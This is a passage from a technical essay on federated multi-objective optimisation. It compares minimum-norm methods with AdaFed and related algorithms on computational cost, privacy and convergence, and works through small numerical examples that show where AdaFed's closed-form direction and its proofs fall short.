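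In Hamidi and Ye's method, DQN-Fed, each client k sends the server its gradient g_k and an extra scalar, g_k · B_k g_k. The server builds a common descent direction along which the clients' losses fall at rates that match these scalars. This corresponds to setting r_k = g_k · B_k g_k in the linear-solve formula.

For a quadratic loss with an exact inverse Hessian, the DQN-Fed scalar g_k · B_k g_k equals twice the gap between the client's current loss and its minimum. AdaFed with γ = 1 uses the whole loss instead. If a client's labels are unpredictable, its loss stays high even at its optimum, so AdaFed keeps giving it a high rate, whereas the DQN-Fed scalar goes to zero as the client approaches that optimum. Losses of deep networks are not quadratic, so this advantage holds only to the extent that the quadratic approximation is accurate.

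Désidéri's fourth version, MGDA IV, had also used estimated Hessians, but to make more sharply curved losses fall faster. Its scale factor, S_k = ‖g_k‖² / (g_k · B_k g_k), measures the curvature along the gradient.

Hamidi and Ye prove a linear-quadratic convergence rate, meaning that the error after each round is bounded by a multiple of the previous error plus a multiple of its square. This rate is per round, and each round requires more computation from the clients. *Accelerated Training of Federated Learning via Second-Order Methods* (2025), a survey, puts the local computation at order n², because clients approximate the inverse Hessian with the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) formula, while uploads remain of order n. The experiments included ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. A full B_k for it would have more than 10¹⁴ entries, so clients would need a limited-memory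 version that stores only recent steps and gradient changes. The method thus moves work from the server, which no longer solves a small quadratic program, to the clients, which may be phones.

### Keeping inequalities

Fixed ratios are a stricter requirement than the original aim that every loss should fall. The conditions g_k · d > 0 are linear in d, so a server can look for a suitable direction with a linear program if it also limits the size of d with linear constraints. *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy* (Della Santa, 2024) uses this approach for general multi-objective problems.

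*FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026), a recent federated method, still uses a quadratic program. It requires a minimum rate of progress for each participating client and, among the directions that meet these requirements, finds the one closest to the FedAvg update. A single linear solve would not be enough, because the server does not know beforehand which requirements will bind.

### One weight update per round

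The server can keep the minimum-norm objective and stop trying to minimise it fully in each round. The gradient of ½λᵀMλ with respect to the weights is Mλ, whose entries are the rates g_k · d. One step of projected gradient descent is therefore

λ ← the projection of λ − βMλ onto the non-negative weights that sum to one,

where β is a step size. Like a Frank–Wolfe step, the update moves weight towards the clients that d helps least, but the server takes only one such step per round and carries the new weights into the next. AFL takes the same kind of step, but it moves weight towards the clients with the highest losses.

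The price is the guarantee for each round. With g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−2, 2), let the server start from equal weights and use β = 0.05. If the gradients stayed the same, the first four rounds would go as follows:

| Round | Weight of client 1 | g_1 · d | g_2 · d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.588 | −0.24 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.647 | −0.06 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.06 | 1.14 |

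Client 1's loss rises for three rounds before the weights adjust enough to stop it. The exact solution, a weight of 10/13 ≈ 0.769, would have prevented this from the start. In real training the gradients also change, so the exact solution keeps moving and the weights always lag behind it. A larger β makes the weights adjust faster, but in this example they settle only if β is below about 0.31, and doubling both gradients would divide that limit by four.

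Slow weights help when gradients are noisy. If the server fixes the weights before the clients draw their batches, they don't depend on the noise in those batches, which removes the bias described in the previous section.

MoCo, SDMGrad and FAMO, three methods from multi-task learning, develop this idea. MoCo computes the weight update from running averages of the gradients, which filter out much of the noise. In a federated version with clients as objectives, the server would have to store a vector of n numbers for each client, and the averages for absent clients would go out of date.

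SDMGrad estimates Mλ from independent batches. In the earlier noise example, the inner product of two independent estimates of client 2's gradient averages 1, the correct value, whereas the squared length of a single estimate averages 2. To use this method, each client would have to send more than one gradient estimate per round. SDMGrad also pulls the direction towards a chosen target, such as the average gradient.

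FAMO avoids inner products by measuring how much the logarithm of each loss changed after the last step, which for a short step is proportional to g_k · d / f_k. It then shifts weight towards the objectives with the least relative improvement. In multi-task learning, this saves computing a separate gradient for every task. Federated clients compute their own gradients anyway, but the server could update the weights from loss values alone. To do so, it would need each client's loss before and after the same step. If the server samples a tenth of the clients at random each round, a client that reports the first loss has only a one-in-ten chance of being sampled in the next round to report the second, so the server would usually have to contact it again.

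## How expensive is the quadratic program?

Papers disagree about how much computing time the quadratic program adds. *Federated Learning Meets Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced FedMGDA+, reports that running a generic solver on the server added negligible overhead, with almost the same running time as FedAvg. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang argue that iterative solvers slow training down when the model is large, and they present AdaFed's formula as the solution. Neither paper gives timings. A count of the operations suggests that both claims are partly right, because the computing time depends on how the server organises the work. Most of the work is computing inner products between the clients' updates, which AdaFed also needs.

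### The work in one round

Count every multiplication and every addition as one operation. With the minimum-norm method, the server does four things in each round:

1. It stores the K updates, which are Kn numbers.
2. It forms the Gram matrix M. Since M is symmetric, K(K+1)/2 inner products are enough. Each takes about 2n operations, so M takes K(K+1)n, or roughly K²n.
3. It solves for the weights. This step uses only the K² entries of M, so its cost no longer depends on n. A Frank–Wolfe iteration takes about 2K² operations, nearly all of them for the product Mλ.
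4. It combines the updates into d, which takes 2Kn operations. FedAvg's weighted average costs the same.

Scaling the updates to unit length adds very little computation. Their squared lengths are already on the diagonal of M, so the server can rescale the entries of M and adjust the final weights instead of rewriting K long vectors.

With ten clients and ResNet-18 (n = 11 million), forming M takes about 1.2 billion operations, and combining the updates takes another 220 million. One Frank–Wolfe iteration takes about 200 operations, so even 1,000 iterations would need about 6,000 times fewer operations than forming M. At this size, starting the solver probably takes longer than its arithmetic. A server that performs 100 billion operations per second would form M in about a hundredth of a second.

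Local training takes far longer than forming M. In one of Mohajer Hamidi and Yang's setups, ten clients shared 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained ResNet-18 for one epoch per round, so each client processed an average of 4,000 images per round. Irshaid and colleagues describe a version of ResNet-18 adapted to small images, which needs about 1.1 billion operations to classify one image and about three times as many to train on it. An epoch on 4,000 images therefore takes about 13 trillion operations, about 11,000 times as many as forming M. Other versions of the network shrink the image early and need far fewer operations. But even if each parameter were involved in only one multiplication and one addition per image on the forward pass, and twice as many on the backward pass, the epoch would take about 260 billion operations, still more than 200 times as many as forming M.

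Communication is slow as well. An update for ResNet-18 is 44 MB at four bytes per parameter. Sending it takes 44 seconds at the upload rate of one megabyte per second that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones.

Since so much of the work in a round happens outside the server, reducing the number of rounds saves more than speeding up the server step. FedPCD solves a quadratic program in every round, yet Irshaid and colleagues report that it reached FedAvg's final accuracy in 10% to 44% of the rounds FedAvg took, depending on the dataset, the data split and the share of clients taking part.

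### A thousand clients in one round

The number of operations needed to compute M grows with the square of the number of clients. For K = 1,000 and the same network, computing M takes about 11 trillion operations, 500 times as many as computing FedAvg's average. This takes nearly two minutes at 100 billion operations per second, or about a second on a graphics processor that sustains 10 trillion.

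Splitting a fixed dataset among more clients leaves each with less work. If 1,000 clients shared the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, each would have only 50, and its epoch would take about 170 billion operations with the small-image version of ResNet-18. Forming M would take 66 times as much arithmetic as one client's training, so the server's step would no longer be negligible unless the server's hardware were much faster than the clients'.

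The quadratic program is still a small part of this computation. An interior-point solver solves a K × K linear system in each iteration, which takes at most about K³ operations, or a billion here. Fifty iterations would add 50 billion operations, about 0.5% of the number needed to compute M. The solver takes more operations than computing M only if K times the number of iterations exceeds n, which can happen when many clients share a tiny model. The smallest network that Hu and colleagues list, for pictures of clothing, has 21,840 parameters. With 1,000 clients, computing M would take 22 billion operations and the solver 50 billion. At 100 billion operations per second, both together would take less than a second, so the solver accounts for most of the computing time only when the total is small.

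Memory may become a problem sooner. FedAvg's server can add each arriving update to a running total and discard it, so it needs room for only one vector (44 MB for ResNet-18). The minimum-norm method has to keep every update until it has computed the weights, which takes 44 GB for 1,000 clients.

Several machines can share this load because an inner product is a sum over parameters. Each machine holds one slice of every update and computes its share of M, and the resulting K × K matrices, which are only 4 MB each, are added together. The server can also start before all the clients have finished, by computing the inner products of each new update with the updates it already has. After the last client reports, only 1,000 of the 500,500 inner products remain, which take about 22 billion operations.

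Methods that remember absent clients need more memory even when few clients take part in a round. FedPCD keeps the latest update of every client that took part within the last H rounds. If each of N clients takes part in a round with probability ρ, the expected number of clients whose updates the server holds, including the current ones, is

N(1 − (1 − ρ)^(H+1)).

With 100 clients, a tenth of them in each round and H = 10, as in some of the FedPCD experiments, this is about 69. For ResNet-18, the server then stores 3 GB of updates instead of 0.44 GB. Stored updates don't change, so the server can reuse their inner products from earlier rounds. It only has to compute those that involve the ten new updates, about 640 out of 2,400.

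### Is AdaFed cheaper?

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang say that AdaFed needs less computation than FedMGDA+ because it computes its direction without iterating over the gradient vectors. They count about 2K²n operations for their version of Gram–Schmidt. A direct count gives the same total. There are about K²/2 pairs of clients, and for each pair the server takes an inner product and then subtracts a multiple of one vector from another, which together take 4n operations.

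This takes twice as much computation as forming M, which needs only the inner products. If the server forms M once and solves the quadratic program from it, FedMGDA+ needs less computation than AdaFed as originally described. AdaFed can avoid the extra computation by using the linear solve from the previous section, which also starts from M. The two methods then differ only in what they do with this K × K matrix.

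The claim can hold if the solver works on the full-length gradients. A server can run Frank–Wolfe without M by keeping the current d as a vector of n numbers and taking its inner product with every client's gradient in each iteration, which takes about 2Kn operations. Hu and colleagues describe this option when they suggest Frank–Wolfe, which they call "conditional gradient", for large numbers of clients. They say the computation per step is proportional to the size of the model and the number of clients.

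The counts for ResNet-18, in billions of operations and leaving out the final combination of the updates, are:

| Server's task | General count | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form M | K(K+1)n | 1.2 | 11,000 |
| 100 Frank–Wolfe iterations, given M | 200K² | 0.00002 | 0.2 |
| Gram–Schmidt, as in AdaFed | 2K²n | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| 100 Frank–Wolfe iterations on full-length gradients | 200Kn | 22 | 2,200 |

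With ten clients, AdaFed needs a tenth of the operations of the full-length solver. With 1,000 clients, the full-length solver needs fewer operations than either AdaFed or forming M. AdaFed compares every client with every other, whereas each Frank–Wolfe iteration compares every client only with the current direction, so AdaFed needs fewer operations when the solver runs for more than about K iterations. A hundred iterations may leave the weights for 1,000 clients far from exact, but an inexact direction can still help every client.

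In their experiments, Hu and colleagues used a generic solver that takes M as its input and does not need to use the gradients again. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang's objection therefore applies only to Hu and colleagues' suggestion for larger problems.

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang also report that AdaFed took almost the same overall time as FedAvg in their own experiments. In support, they cite Hu and colleagues' statement that FedMGDA+ has negligible overhead, and add that AdaFed's is lower still. But if FedMGDA+ has negligible overhead, there is almost none for AdaFed to remove, which undermines the claim that AdaFed solves a complexity problem.

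Hu and colleagues' statement is believable for the problems they studied. They mostly sampled ten clients per round, and the networks they list have at most 1.2 million parameters. In the journal version, they explain that they chose medium-sized models because federated learning has to run on devices with moderate computing power. Their CIFAR-10 network has about 800,000 parameters, so computing M for ten clients takes 88 million operations. A client needs roughly that many to train on a single picture, and each client trained on 400 pictures per round. But we can't tell from their observation what happens with hundreds of clients and much larger networks.

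Gram–Schmidt's one advantage over M is numerical accuracy. Suppose two gradients of unit length differ by an angle of 0.0001 radians. Their inner product is about 0.999999995, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradients look identical in M. Gram–Schmidt subtracts one vector from the other and still finds a difference of length 0.0001. This rounding hardly affects the minimum-norm direction, because swapping one of the two gradients for the other barely changes the convex hull. It matters more for AdaFed, whose fixed ratios can depend on small differences between gradients. The server can avoid the problem by computing the inner products in 64-bit arithmetic, and clients with different data are unlikely to send such similar updates anyway.

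Guo and colleagues raise a broader and more recent objection, that multi-objective methods such as FedMGDA involve complex two-level optimisation and so much communication that they are "computationally prohibitive" at large scale. The communication objection doesn't apply to FedMGDA+, in which each client uploads one vector of n numbers, as in FedAvg. In Guo and colleagues' own method, FedFew, each client uploads three such vectors with the three models they recommend. Each AdaFed client also uploads its loss, which adds four bytes to 44 MB.

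The objection about computation has some force when a thousand or more clients take part in each round, because the size of M grows quadratically with their number. FedFew's server avoids this growth by computing its weights directly from the losses. But M's size depends on how many clients take part in a round, so a federation of 100,000 phones that samples 50 at a time needs only a 50 × 50 matrix. Forming that matrix for ResNet-18 takes about 28 billion operations.

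### Individual updates and secure aggregation

Clients still lose privacy if the quadratic program is removed, because an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. Secure aggregation protocols address this by revealing only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In the simplest version, two clients agree on a random vector r. One uploads v_1 + r and the other uploads v_2 − r. Each upload looks random by itself, but r cancels when the server adds them.

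FedAvg needs only the sum, so it works unchanged if each client multiplies its update by its weight before adding the random vector. The minimum-norm method doesn't work unchanged, because it needs v_1 · v_2, and the inner product of the masked vectors is a different number, dominated by r if r is large. AdaFed and the linear-solve formula have the same problem even though they have closed forms, because they need the same inner products.

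Irshaid and colleagues concede this limitation for FedPCD and call for versions that protect privacy better. They attribute it to the history of stored updates, which requires the server to see each client's pseudo-gradient individually. But FedPCD would have the same limitation even without the history, because it requires a minimum rate of progress for each participating client, and the server can't check that rate from the sum alone.

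Some of the methods that change the objective can run under secure aggregation, because the server needs only sums over clients. In q-FFL, it needs the sum of the clients' vectors and the sum of their numbers h_k. TERM can work the same way. Each client uploads its update multiplied by λ_k e^(τ f_k), together with the multiplier, and the server divides the sum of the multiplied updates by the sum of the multipliers. These methods shift weight towards clients with high losses, but they do not guarantee a common descent direction.

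A server could also approximate the minimum-norm method by updating the weights only once per round, as described in the previous section. That update requires the rates g_k · d but not the gradients. The server could tell each client its current weight, collect the weighted gradients through secure aggregation and use their sum as d. Once the server broadcasts the new model, each client can recover d from the change in the model and reply with the number g_k · d. The server would then see K numbers instead of K vectors, which would reveal less information but still some. Solving the program fully within a round would require another masked upload for each iteration, at 44 MB per client for ResNet-18. A single update per round adds almost no traffic, but it loses the guarantee for each round.

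### One upload per task

When each client has several tasks, communication becomes the main overhead, because clients in Yang and colleagues' FMGDA and FSMGDA upload one update per task. For an online shop with three losses and a model the size of ResNet-18, each client uploads 132 MB per round, which takes more than two minutes at one megabyte per second.

The quadratic program is tiny because M has one row per task, not one per client. With three tasks, forming it takes about 130 million operations, however many clients take part. A closed-form direction would save almost nothing here, because the uploads take up nearly all the time.

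*Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) reduces uploads with an algorithm called FedCMOO. Each client sends a single aggregated gradient, so the traffic doesn't grow with the number of objectives. The client obtains this gradient with a randomised singular value decomposition. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix, here the one whose S columns are a client's task gradients, as a sum of simple terms in order of size. Each term is a vector of n numbers multiplied by a vector of S numbers, so keeping only the largest term takes n + S numbers instead of Sn. The randomised version approximates the largest terms without computing the full decomposition.

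Such a compression loses less when the gradients are similar. If they all point in the same direction, one piece reproduces them exactly. If they are perpendicular and equally long, one piece keeps only 1/S of their total squared length, which is a third for the shop. Conflicting tasks can still compress well, because two directly opposed gradients also fit in one piece, with coefficients of opposite sign.

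FedCMOO's saving does not carry over to the setting where each client is an objective. Each client then has only one gradient, so it has nothing to merge before uploading, and any compression across objectives would have to combine vectors from different clients.

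## Does avoiding the quadratic program change the solution?

Solving the quadratic program is fast when a few dozen clients take part in a round, so speed alone is a weak reason to replace it with a formula. A replacement should at least give an equally good direction. Fiorini and colleagues noted that the direct method behind AdaFed generally gives a different direction from the original minimum-norm method. The published formulas are enough to work out when the two directions differ and where each leads. The results below are derived from those formulas rather than reported in the papers, and the examples are small enough to check by hand.

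### The affine hull and the convex hull

The minimum-norm direction is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the client gradients. AdaFed's direction satisfies g_k · d = r_k ‖d‖² for every client, where r_k = |f_k|^γ. If we divide each gradient by its r_k and write h_k = g_k / r_k, the condition becomes

h_k · d = ‖d‖², or (h_k − d) · d = 0.

The line from the tip of d to any h_k is therefore perpendicular to d. The linear-solve formula, d = G M⁻¹r / (rᵀM⁻¹r), also makes d a combination of the h_k, with weights r_k (M⁻¹r)_k / (rᵀM⁻¹r). These weights sum to one, so d lies in the affine hull of the loss-scaled gradients, where weights can be negative. Since d meets this hull at a right angle, its tip is the hull's nearest point to the origin, which makes AdaFed's direction the shortest vector in the hull.

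AdaFed therefore changes the problem by scaling the gradients by the losses and by dropping the requirement that weights be non-negative. Setting γ = 0 removes the scaling and isolates the effect of allowing negative weights. If the gradients are linearly independent, the weights are then the entries of M⁻¹1 divided by their sum, where 1 is the vector of K ones. If no weight is negative, the resulting vector also lies in the convex hull and must be the shortest vector there, so the two methods agree. Otherwise, the vector lies outside the hull, because linearly independent gradients allow only one set of weights for each vector, and the two methods disagree.

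For two clients, AdaFed with γ = 0 is Sener and Koltun's formula without the clipping, so the methods agree when g_1 · g_2 is no larger than the squared length of the shorter gradient.

With more clients, it is enough that no two gradients have a positive inner product. Suppose some weights were negative anyway. Write d = p − q, where p collects the terms with positive weights and q the terms with negative weights, with their signs reversed. Then

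q · d = q · p − ‖q‖²,

which is negative, since q · p cannot be positive. But q · d is also a sum of the rates g_k · d with positive coefficients, and all those rates are positive, so no weight can have been negative. The argument works for any γ.

Negative weights therefore come from agreement between clients. In Gwardys and colleagues' five-client split of CIFAR-10, 99% of client pairs conflicted on average, so all ten pairs must have conflicted in at least about 90% of rounds. In those rounds, AdaFed with γ = 0 would have computed the minimum-norm direction.

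### What a negative weight does

Let g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (2, 1). Their inner product is 2, which exceeds ‖g_1‖² = 1, so the methods disagree. The losses fall at these rates per unit of distance:

| Method | Direction | Weights | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| AdaFed, γ = 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both clients do worse under the formula. The server steps against d, so the second parameter goes up. Client 1's loss doesn't depend on that parameter to first order, and client 2's loss rises with it. The increase therefore only slows client 2's improvement to client 1's rate, and it uses up part of the step that could have helped both.

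The negative weight doesn't appear in AdaFed's calculation. The recursion turns the gradients into the perpendicular vectors z_1 = (1, 0) and z_2 = (0, −1) and gives each a weight of ½. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang argue that the result lies in the convex hull because these weights are positive. They do place it in the convex hull of z_1 and z_2, but z_2 = 2g_1 − g_2, which is outside the convex hull of the client gradients.

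Scaling by the losses helps only if the losses happen to suit the gradients. In this example, both weights are non-negative only when r_2 is between 2 and 2.5 times r_1. If client 2's loss is four times client 1's and γ = 1, client 1 gets a negative weight. The losses then fall at rates of 0.45 and 1.79, still below the rates of 1 and 2 for the minimum-norm direction.

A negative weight is always wasteful in this sense. Let p be the vector closest to d among all combinations of the gradients with non-negative weights, whatever their sum. By a standard property of such projections, p is shorter than d, and the remainder d − p has a zero or negative inner product with every client gradient, so g_k · p ≥ g_k · d for every client. If the server scales p up to the length of d, every loss falls faster than along d. In the example, p = (0.5, 0) is shorter than d but already gives rates of 0.5 and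 1, compared with 0.5 and 0.5 for d.

Finding p requires a quadratic program, so this repair has no closed form. To find the minimum-norm direction, a server can still start with the linear solve for γ = 0 and check the signs of the K weights. If none is negative, they give the exact answer. Otherwise, the server can run Wolfe's method on the same matrix M.

### How much agreement is enough

In larger groups of clients, modest agreement can produce negative weights. Suppose that every pair of gradients has the same cosine c > 0. Let v_k = r_k / ‖g_k‖, the rate that the formula assigns to client k relative to the length of its gradient, and let v̄ be the average over the clients. Solving Ma = r shows that client k gets a negative weight when

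v_k < v̄ · cK / (1 − c + cK).

The fraction on the right takes these values:

| Cosine between gradients | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With 100 clients and a cosine of 0.5, a client whose v_k is slightly more than 1% below the average already gets a negative weight. This happens to clients with long gradients when γ = 0, and to clients whose losses are small relative to their gradient lengths when γ is larger.

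The damage is often moderate. In an example with ten clients, every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.5, nine gradients have length 1, and one has length 2. Along the minimum-norm direction, the nine clients' losses fall at a rate of 0.75 per unit of distance and the tenth's at 1.34. With γ = 0, AdaFed reduces all ten losses at a rate of 0.69. Compared with the minimum-norm direction, the nine clients make 7% less progress and the tenth makes almost 50% less.

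It can also be severe, even when all gradients are equally long. Hu, Ho and Yu constructed an example for IMTL-G, a closed-form method from multi-task learning that requires the direction to have the same inner product with every unit-length gradient. As *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) explains, its closed form comes from requiring only that the weights sum to one. With unit-length gradients, IMTL-G gives the same direction as AdaFed with γ = 0. The three gradients in one version of the example are approximately

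(0.87, −0.5, 0), (−0.87, −0.5, 0) and (0, −0.995, 0.1).

The minimum-norm direction is halfway between the first two gradients, and it lowers the three losses at rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.995. The third client needs no weight because this direction already lowers its loss quickly. The closed form has to lower all three losses at the same rate, which is possible only if d is almost perpendicular to all three gradients. Each loss then falls at a rate of 0.1.

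If the first two gradients are ten times longer, IMTL-G's direction raises all three losses. Its weights on the original gradients add up to a negative number, so dividing by that number to make them sum to one reverses the direction. AdaFed avoids this because it divides by rᵀM⁻¹r, which is positive whenever the gradients are independent.

### Where whole runs end

A direction that is slower in each round might still lead to a better model. To compare where different directions lead, we can let the step size shrink until training follows a smooth path. *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (2014) studies the minimum-norm direction in this setting.

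Along AdaFed's path, the losses fall at rates proportional to f_k^γ. This leaves certain quantities unchanged from start to finish:

- for γ = 0, the difference f_j − f_k between any two clients' losses;
- for γ = 1, the ratio f_j / f_k;
- for any other γ, the difference f_j^(1−γ) − f_k^(1−γ).

The losses at the start thus restrict where the run can end. The minimum-norm method also preserves differences in loss, but only between clients that both have positive weight, since the loss of a client with zero weight can fall faster than theirs.

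Consider a model with two parameters, w = (x, y), and two clients with the losses

f_1 = ½(x² + y²) and f_2 = ½((x − 1)² + y²).

The Pareto-optimal models form the segment from (0, 0), client 1's optimum, to (1, 0), client 2's. Training starts at (2, 1), where the losses are 2.5 and 1. With exact gradients and very small steps, the runs end as follows:

| Method | End point | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Pareto stationary? |
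|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | yes |
| Minimum norm, unit-length gradients | (0.911, 0) | 0.415 | 0.004 | yes |
| AdaFed, γ = 1 | (0.613, 0) | 0.188 | 0.075 | yes |
| AdaFed, γ = 0 | (2, 0) | 2.000 | 0.500 | no |

The minimum-norm method puts all the weight on client 2, which has the shorter gradient, and moves straight to that client's optimum. Scaling the gradients to unit length makes the distances to the two optima shrink at the same rate, so their difference stays at √5 − √2 ≈ 0.822. The run with scaled gradients therefore reaches the segment at the one point where the distances differ by that amount.

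With γ = 1, the ratio of the losses stays at 2.5, and the model follows a circular arc to the segment. Client 2's weight is negative until x falls to 1, which wastes part of each early step. At the start, the two losses fall at rates of 1.58 and 0.63 per unit of distance, compared with 2.12 and 1.41 for the minimum-norm direction, so both clients progress more slowly at first. But the fixed ratio keeps the model from moving toward client 2's optimum, and the run ends with a lower average loss and a smaller gap between the two losses.

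With γ = 0, the run fails. The difference f_1 − f_2 equals x − ½, so keeping it fixed also fixes x. The model moves straight down from (2, 1) towards (2, 0), where the gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 0). Weights of −1 and 2 cancel them, so d is zero. But both gradients point right, so a step to the left would lower both losses.

This failure also occurs for positive γ. From the same starting point, every γ below about 0.44 leads to a model to the right of the segment. For γ = 0.1, the model is near (1.93, 0). Mohajer Hamidi and Yang require γ to be positive, although they also tested γ = 0, and they chose values ranging from 0.1 (for lines from Shakespeare) to 5 (for CIFAR-10). The threshold of 0.44 doesn't carry over to their data, where the losses and starting points are different.

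By contrast, the minimum-norm method and AdaFed with γ = 0 follow the same path from (0.3, 1) to (0.3, 0), where the losses are 0.045 and 0.245. At the start, the inner product of the gradients is 0.79, which is positive but less than the squared length of the shorter gradient, 1.09. In this example, the two methods agree from every starting point with x between 0 and 1. AdaFed with γ = 0 fails to reach a Pareto-stationary model from any other starting point.

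### The client with the least room to improve

Because these quantities are preserved, one client among many can limit how far every loss falls. With γ = 1, all losses fall by the same percentage over the whole run, so if one client's loss can fall by at most 30%, perhaps because many of its labels are unpredictable, no other client's loss can fall by more than 30%. With γ = 0, all losses fall by the same absolute amount, so the limit applies to that amount instead. Under the minimum-norm method, clients with zero weight are not subject to this limit.

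A larger γ doesn't remove the limit for clients that start with equal losses. Their required rates are equal for any γ, so their losses stay equal. A new network starts close to this case, because a classifier that spreads its guesses evenly over ten classes gives every client a loss of about 2.3, whatever its data. If all the losses started exactly equal, γ would not change the path. Its effect in real training must therefore come from small differences in the initial losses and from differences that sampling, noise and finite step sizes create later.

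Those departures from the exact path also loosen the limit. When the server samples a tenth of the clients, it fixes the ratios only among the clients in that round, so the other clients' losses can drift. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang tracked one client with a high initial loss and one with a low initial loss, and the two losses were almost the same by the end on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used γ = 1 on CIFAR-100, where an exact run would keep the ratio constant and close the gap only as both losses approached zero. Their plots are compatible with that but can't show whether the ratio stayed constant.

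### What AdaFed's convergence proofs leave open

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang prove three convergence theorems. In two of them, one for noisy gradients and one for several local steps, they prove that the smallest length d has reached so far goes to zero. They infer from this that the model approaches Pareto stationarity.

The inference is correct for the minimum-norm method, as Hu and colleagues show for the update underlying FedMGDA+. Hu, Ho and Yu extend it to any direction in the convex hull, since no vector there is shorter than the minimum-norm one. AdaFed's direction can be shorter because it may lie outside the hull. At (2, 0.1) in the example, AdaFed's direction with γ = 0 has length 0.1, while the shortest vector in the convex hull has length 1.005. As d approaches zero, some weights summing to one nearly cancel the scaled gradients, but those weights can be negative.

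AdaFed's most common setting, γ = 1, can fail in the same way. If we add 1 to both losses in the example, as if each client had some labels that no model could predict, the losses at (2, 1) become 3.5 and 2, a ratio of 1.75. The ratio is never above 1.5 on the segment of Pareto-optimal models, so the run cannot reach that segment. It ends near (1.28, 0) with losses of 1.82 and 1.04, although both would be lower at (1, 0), where they are 1.5 and 1. The added constant does not affect the minimum-norm method, which still ends at (1, 0). It would not affect DQN-Fed either, because DQN-Fed's rates depend on gradients and curvature, not on the losses themselves.

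The same two theorems contain a smaller error. Their proofs use the bound

f_k(w − ηd) ≤ f_k(w) − η(1 − Lη)‖d‖²,

apart from terms for noise and local training. This bound needs g_k · d ≥ ‖d‖², which holds for the minimum-norm direction. For AdaFed, g_k · d = r_k‖d‖², so the bound is guaranteed only if r_k is at least 1. With positive γ, that means a loss of at least 1. A classifier's loss drops below 1 once it gives the correct labels a probability above 37% on (geometric) average, which is an ordinary stage of training.

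The theorems therefore allow steps that overshoot badly. For a single client with the loss ½x² and γ = 1, the largest permitted step size is ½, which takes the model from x = 0.1 to x = −9.9. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang's own step-size rule would have forbidden this step. If the losses stay above some positive level, a smaller step size fixes the proof that d vanishes. The inference to Pareto stationarity still fails, because the example with the added constant meets this condition, with both losses always above 1.

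The third theorem covers exact gradients and strongly convex losses. It concludes that the distance from w to w*, the nearest Pareto-stationary model, goes to zero. The proof writes d as a combination of the client gradients with weights a_k. For each client, strong convexity with constant σ gives

g_k · (w − w*) ≥ f_k(w) − f_k(w*) + ½σ‖w − w*‖².

The proof multiplies each of these inequalities by its weight a_k and adds the results. This step is valid only if every weight is non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

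For the proof to work, this sum must make (w − w*) · d at least a fixed fraction of ‖w − w*‖². This condition fails on the path with γ = 0. At (2, y), with y between 0 and 1, the nearest Pareto-stationary model is (1, 0) and d = (0, y). The inner product is y² and the squared distance is 1 + y², so as y goes to 0, the inner product goes to 0 and the squared distance goes to 1. The example with γ = 1 and an added constant also contradicts the theorem's conclusion. Its losses are strongly convex, its gradients are exact and stay bounded along the path, and both clients take part in every round.

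### Does the number of parameters help?

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang can reply that they assume linearly independent gradients, and that the runs in these examples stop only where the gradients are dependent. Exact dependence is rare in large networks. For K gradients with n entries each to be dependent, n − K + 1 separate conditions must generally hold at once, and a model picked at random almost never satisfies them.

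But the gradients at a Pareto-stationary model are linearly dependent, because some weighted average of them is zero. Any run that converges to such a model therefore approaches a point where the assumption fails. The assumption also holds at every step of the failed runs above, whose gradients become dependent only in the limit.

Adding parameters doesn't prevent this. Suppose two clients have the losses ½‖w − a‖² and ½‖w − b‖², where a and b are vectors with a million entries. The two gradients are linearly dependent only if w is on the line through a and b, and a random starting point won't be on it. But with γ = 0, the run moves w straight toward that line, keeping its coordinate along the line fixed while its distance from the line shrinks. The run ends between a and b only if w's starting coordinate was between theirs.

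A better defence of AdaFed is that, in high dimensions, the gradients of clients with little in common tend to be nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular gradients always get positive weights. If no weight is negative, the server can rescale d so that it lies in the convex hull of the gradients. Hu, Ho and Yu's theorem then guarantees convergence to Pareto stationarity for suitable step sizes, without assuming that the gradients are independent. Hu, Ho and Yu apply this reasoning to Nash-MTL, which always has positive weights but whose original proof also assumed independence. The reasoning applies to AdaFed only while the clients' gradients don't agree too much, which depends on the data and the stage of training.

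The published measurements don't show how often AdaFed stops short of the Pareto front. In three CIFAR-10 runs, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang found that the length of d tends to zero, which would happen whether or not AdaFed reached the front. The share of clients that improve doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since every loss keeps falling on the way to (2, 0). One could test this directly by solving the quadratic program once, over all the clients, at the end of training. If the minimum-norm direction is still long while AdaFed's is close to zero, every client could have had a lower loss.

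## Should the update be a compromise among clients or a corrected average?

The minimum-norm method and AdaFed compute their update directions from the client gradients without reference to the direction of the average gradient. If a step along the average already helps every client, replacing it with a compromise protects no one and reduces the average loss more slowly. Several methods therefore start from the average and correct it only where it would harm a client. Others keep the compromise but add fairness as an objective.

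### Projecting away conflicts

FedFV, the method introduced in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, repairs the client updates before averaging them. The server sorts the participating clients by training loss, lowest first. It then takes a copy v of each client's update and compares it with the other clients' original updates g_j in that order. Whenever v · g_j is negative, the server removes the conflicting part:

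v ← v − (v · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j.

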